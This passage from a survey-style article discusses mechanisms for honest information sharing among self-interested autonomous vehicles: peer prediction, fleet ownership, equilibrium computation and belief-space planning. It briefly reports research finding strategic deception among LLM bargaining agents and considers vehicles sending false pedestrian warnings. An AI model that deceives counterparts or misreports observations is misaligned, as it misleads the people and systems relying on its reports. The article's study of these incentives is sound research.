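*Peer prediction* instead rewards B when its report agrees with that of another witness. If C has an equally good and independent view and reports honestly, a reward of 2.3 for each match is enough to keep B honest. But B and C would also match every time if both always reported a pedestrian, and they would benefit from A's braking as well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which paid respondents soon coordinated on untruthful reports that earned them more. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that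 makes honesty attractive to a wider range of people, including those who dislike risk. The scheme still needs a second witness, and A needs B's report less when a second witness is available.

A planner can avoid asking for private information. In *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025) adjust the timestamps on vehicles' requests to cross junctions, so that cars on overused routes wait longer. In tests on a model of the Sioux Falls road network, this closed up to 71 per cent of the gap between selfish and ideal route choices. The scheme responds to the routes that vehicles take, which roadside units can track, so it can't reveal a pedestrian whom only B has seen.

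### Sharing within one fleet

If the same company owns A and B and programs them to minimize the fleet's total costs, B gives A's costs as much weight as its own. That is well above the 52 per cent needed for B to be honest, so the company doesn't need fines or payments.

Trusting only reports from the same fleet reduces coverage. If five fleets of equal size owned every vehicle on the road, the chance that B or C belonged to A's fleet would be 36 per cent. In the other 64 per cent of cases, A would have no report it could trust, even with two well-placed vehicles at the junction.

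### What recent experiments have tested

Experiments from 2026 have tested bargaining between self-interested agents more than honest reporting by vehicles. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), one language model represents all autonomous vehicles and another all human-driven ones. They negotiate over road space, and each produces private assessments and public positions. *Sharing the Road* (2026) uses a similar set-up and explains that it models whole populations, not conversations between individual vehicles. Neither set-up tests whether a vehicle would report a pedestrian who does not exist.

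Results from outside driving are mixed. In the negotiation games of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), free messages between language models raised joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent under competitive conditions. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining models and warned of the risk from agents trained to maximize financial gain. Messages can therefore be useful even when goals conflict, but the negotiators could both gain from a good deal, whereas B gains nothing if A has an accurate belief about the kerb.

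Other work covers the opposite case, where an operator has the information and the vehicles decide what to do with it. *Information Design for Behaviorally Stable Platooning* (2026) studies how an operator should announce a chance to save fuel by driving close together so that enough self-interested vehicles choose to join.

### Computing an equilibrium from shared information

Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players who each make a single decision with full information. Most theorists doubt that PPAD-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Correlated equilibria are easier to find because the conditions on the joint recommendations are linear.

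Liu and Zhang's quasi-polynomial guarantees follow the same division. They cover approximate Nash equilibria only if the vehicles have either the same goal or directly opposed ones. Vehicles in traffic usually have neither, since A and B both want to avoid a crash but disagree about who should wait. In such mixed cases, the guarantees cover only correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Vehicles may therefore need a shared source of randomness as well as shared observations. A roadside unit could provide it by broadcasting a random number at every step.

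The guarantee also covers vehicles that drive selfishly, but not if they can choose what to report. In Liu and Zhang's model, a fixed rule determines what each vehicle adds to the common information. If B could choose its reports, the meaning of "pedestrian" would depend on B's policy. After receiving that message, A would assign a probability of 0.67 to a pedestrian being there if B were honest, and 0.1 if B always warned. The method requires beliefs that don't depend on earlier policies, so it can't simply treat false reports as extra actions.

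### Acting on private beliefs

Vehicles that don't trust each other's messages can still learn from each other's driving. *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) studies two players with different goals and private, noisy measurements of the same changing state. Each player can see the other's past actions but not its measurements. To interpret those actions, each player needs a belief about the other's beliefs, which leads to the same regress as in an interactive POMDP.

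Hambly and colleagues keep the problem manageable by assuming that each player's action is a linear function of its estimate, and that each knows the other's function. Suppose B brakes by 0.5 metres per second squared for every metre per second by which it thinks a lorry ahead is slower than itself. If B brakes at 2, A can infer that B's estimate is 4 metres per second. If A's own estimate is 6, and the errors are independent and equally large, the best combined estimate is 5, with half the variance. They derive the exact correction for the general case and a Nash equilibrium in which both players use it.

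Their main result assumes that each player's measurements contain information about every part of the state. The van example violates this assumption because A's sensors provide no information about the kerb. A would also need to know B's goals exactly, or it might mistake B's impatience for evidence of an empty road.

Planners can also stop the regress after one level. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) assumes that A's belief about B's position and speed matches B's own. Its planner represents beliefs as Gaussian distributions and repeatedly improves the vehicles' plans until none can gain from a small change to its own. The running time is polynomial in the number of vehicles and linear in the number of time steps in the plan, but the result is only a local equilibrium, so a vehicle might still gain from a large change. In simulated races,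 cars using this planner won 44 per cent more often than cars that ignored the other drivers' reactions, and 34 per cent more often than cars that ignored uncertainty.

Racing also shows that a selfish vehicle may want others to have less information. Schwarting and colleagues point out that a car can push a rival into a dark part of the track, where the rival's observations are poor. On an ordinary road, a car could also gain by blocking another's view.

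*Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that lets robots with different goals coordinate without exchanging observations. Before setting out, the robots share their goals, policies and rules for forming estimates. During the task, each robot uses only its own measurements and predicts the others' actions by assuming their estimates match its own. The planner alternates between improving the policies and improving the estimates, so that the policies account for the robots' uncertainty.

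This reduced the robots' average cost by up to 40 per cent compared with game-theoretic planners that ignored the uncertainty. In a further test, the robots used up to 79 per cent fewer groups of measurements, with a 4 per cent higher cost. The comparison doesn't include robots that communicate, so it doesn't show how much a channel would have helped. The assumption of equal estimates would fail at the van. A would predict that B, like A, has no information about the kerb, when in fact B can see it and A needs that view. Rival companies would also have to publish their vehicles' true goals, which would give them a new opportunity to misreport.

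Recent theory on learning when to communicate doesn't cover such misreporting, because it deals only with teams. Liu and colleagues let a planner choose which stored items each vehicle reveals, and they give all vehicles the same reward. In *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2024), two agents with a common cost decide at each step whether to exchange information. In both models a vehicle can keep an item private but can't falsify it. If B has four private items with two possible values each, being able to lie would raise its options from 16 to 81. Neither paper shows whether planning remains quasi-polynomial when vehicles can lie and have separate goals.
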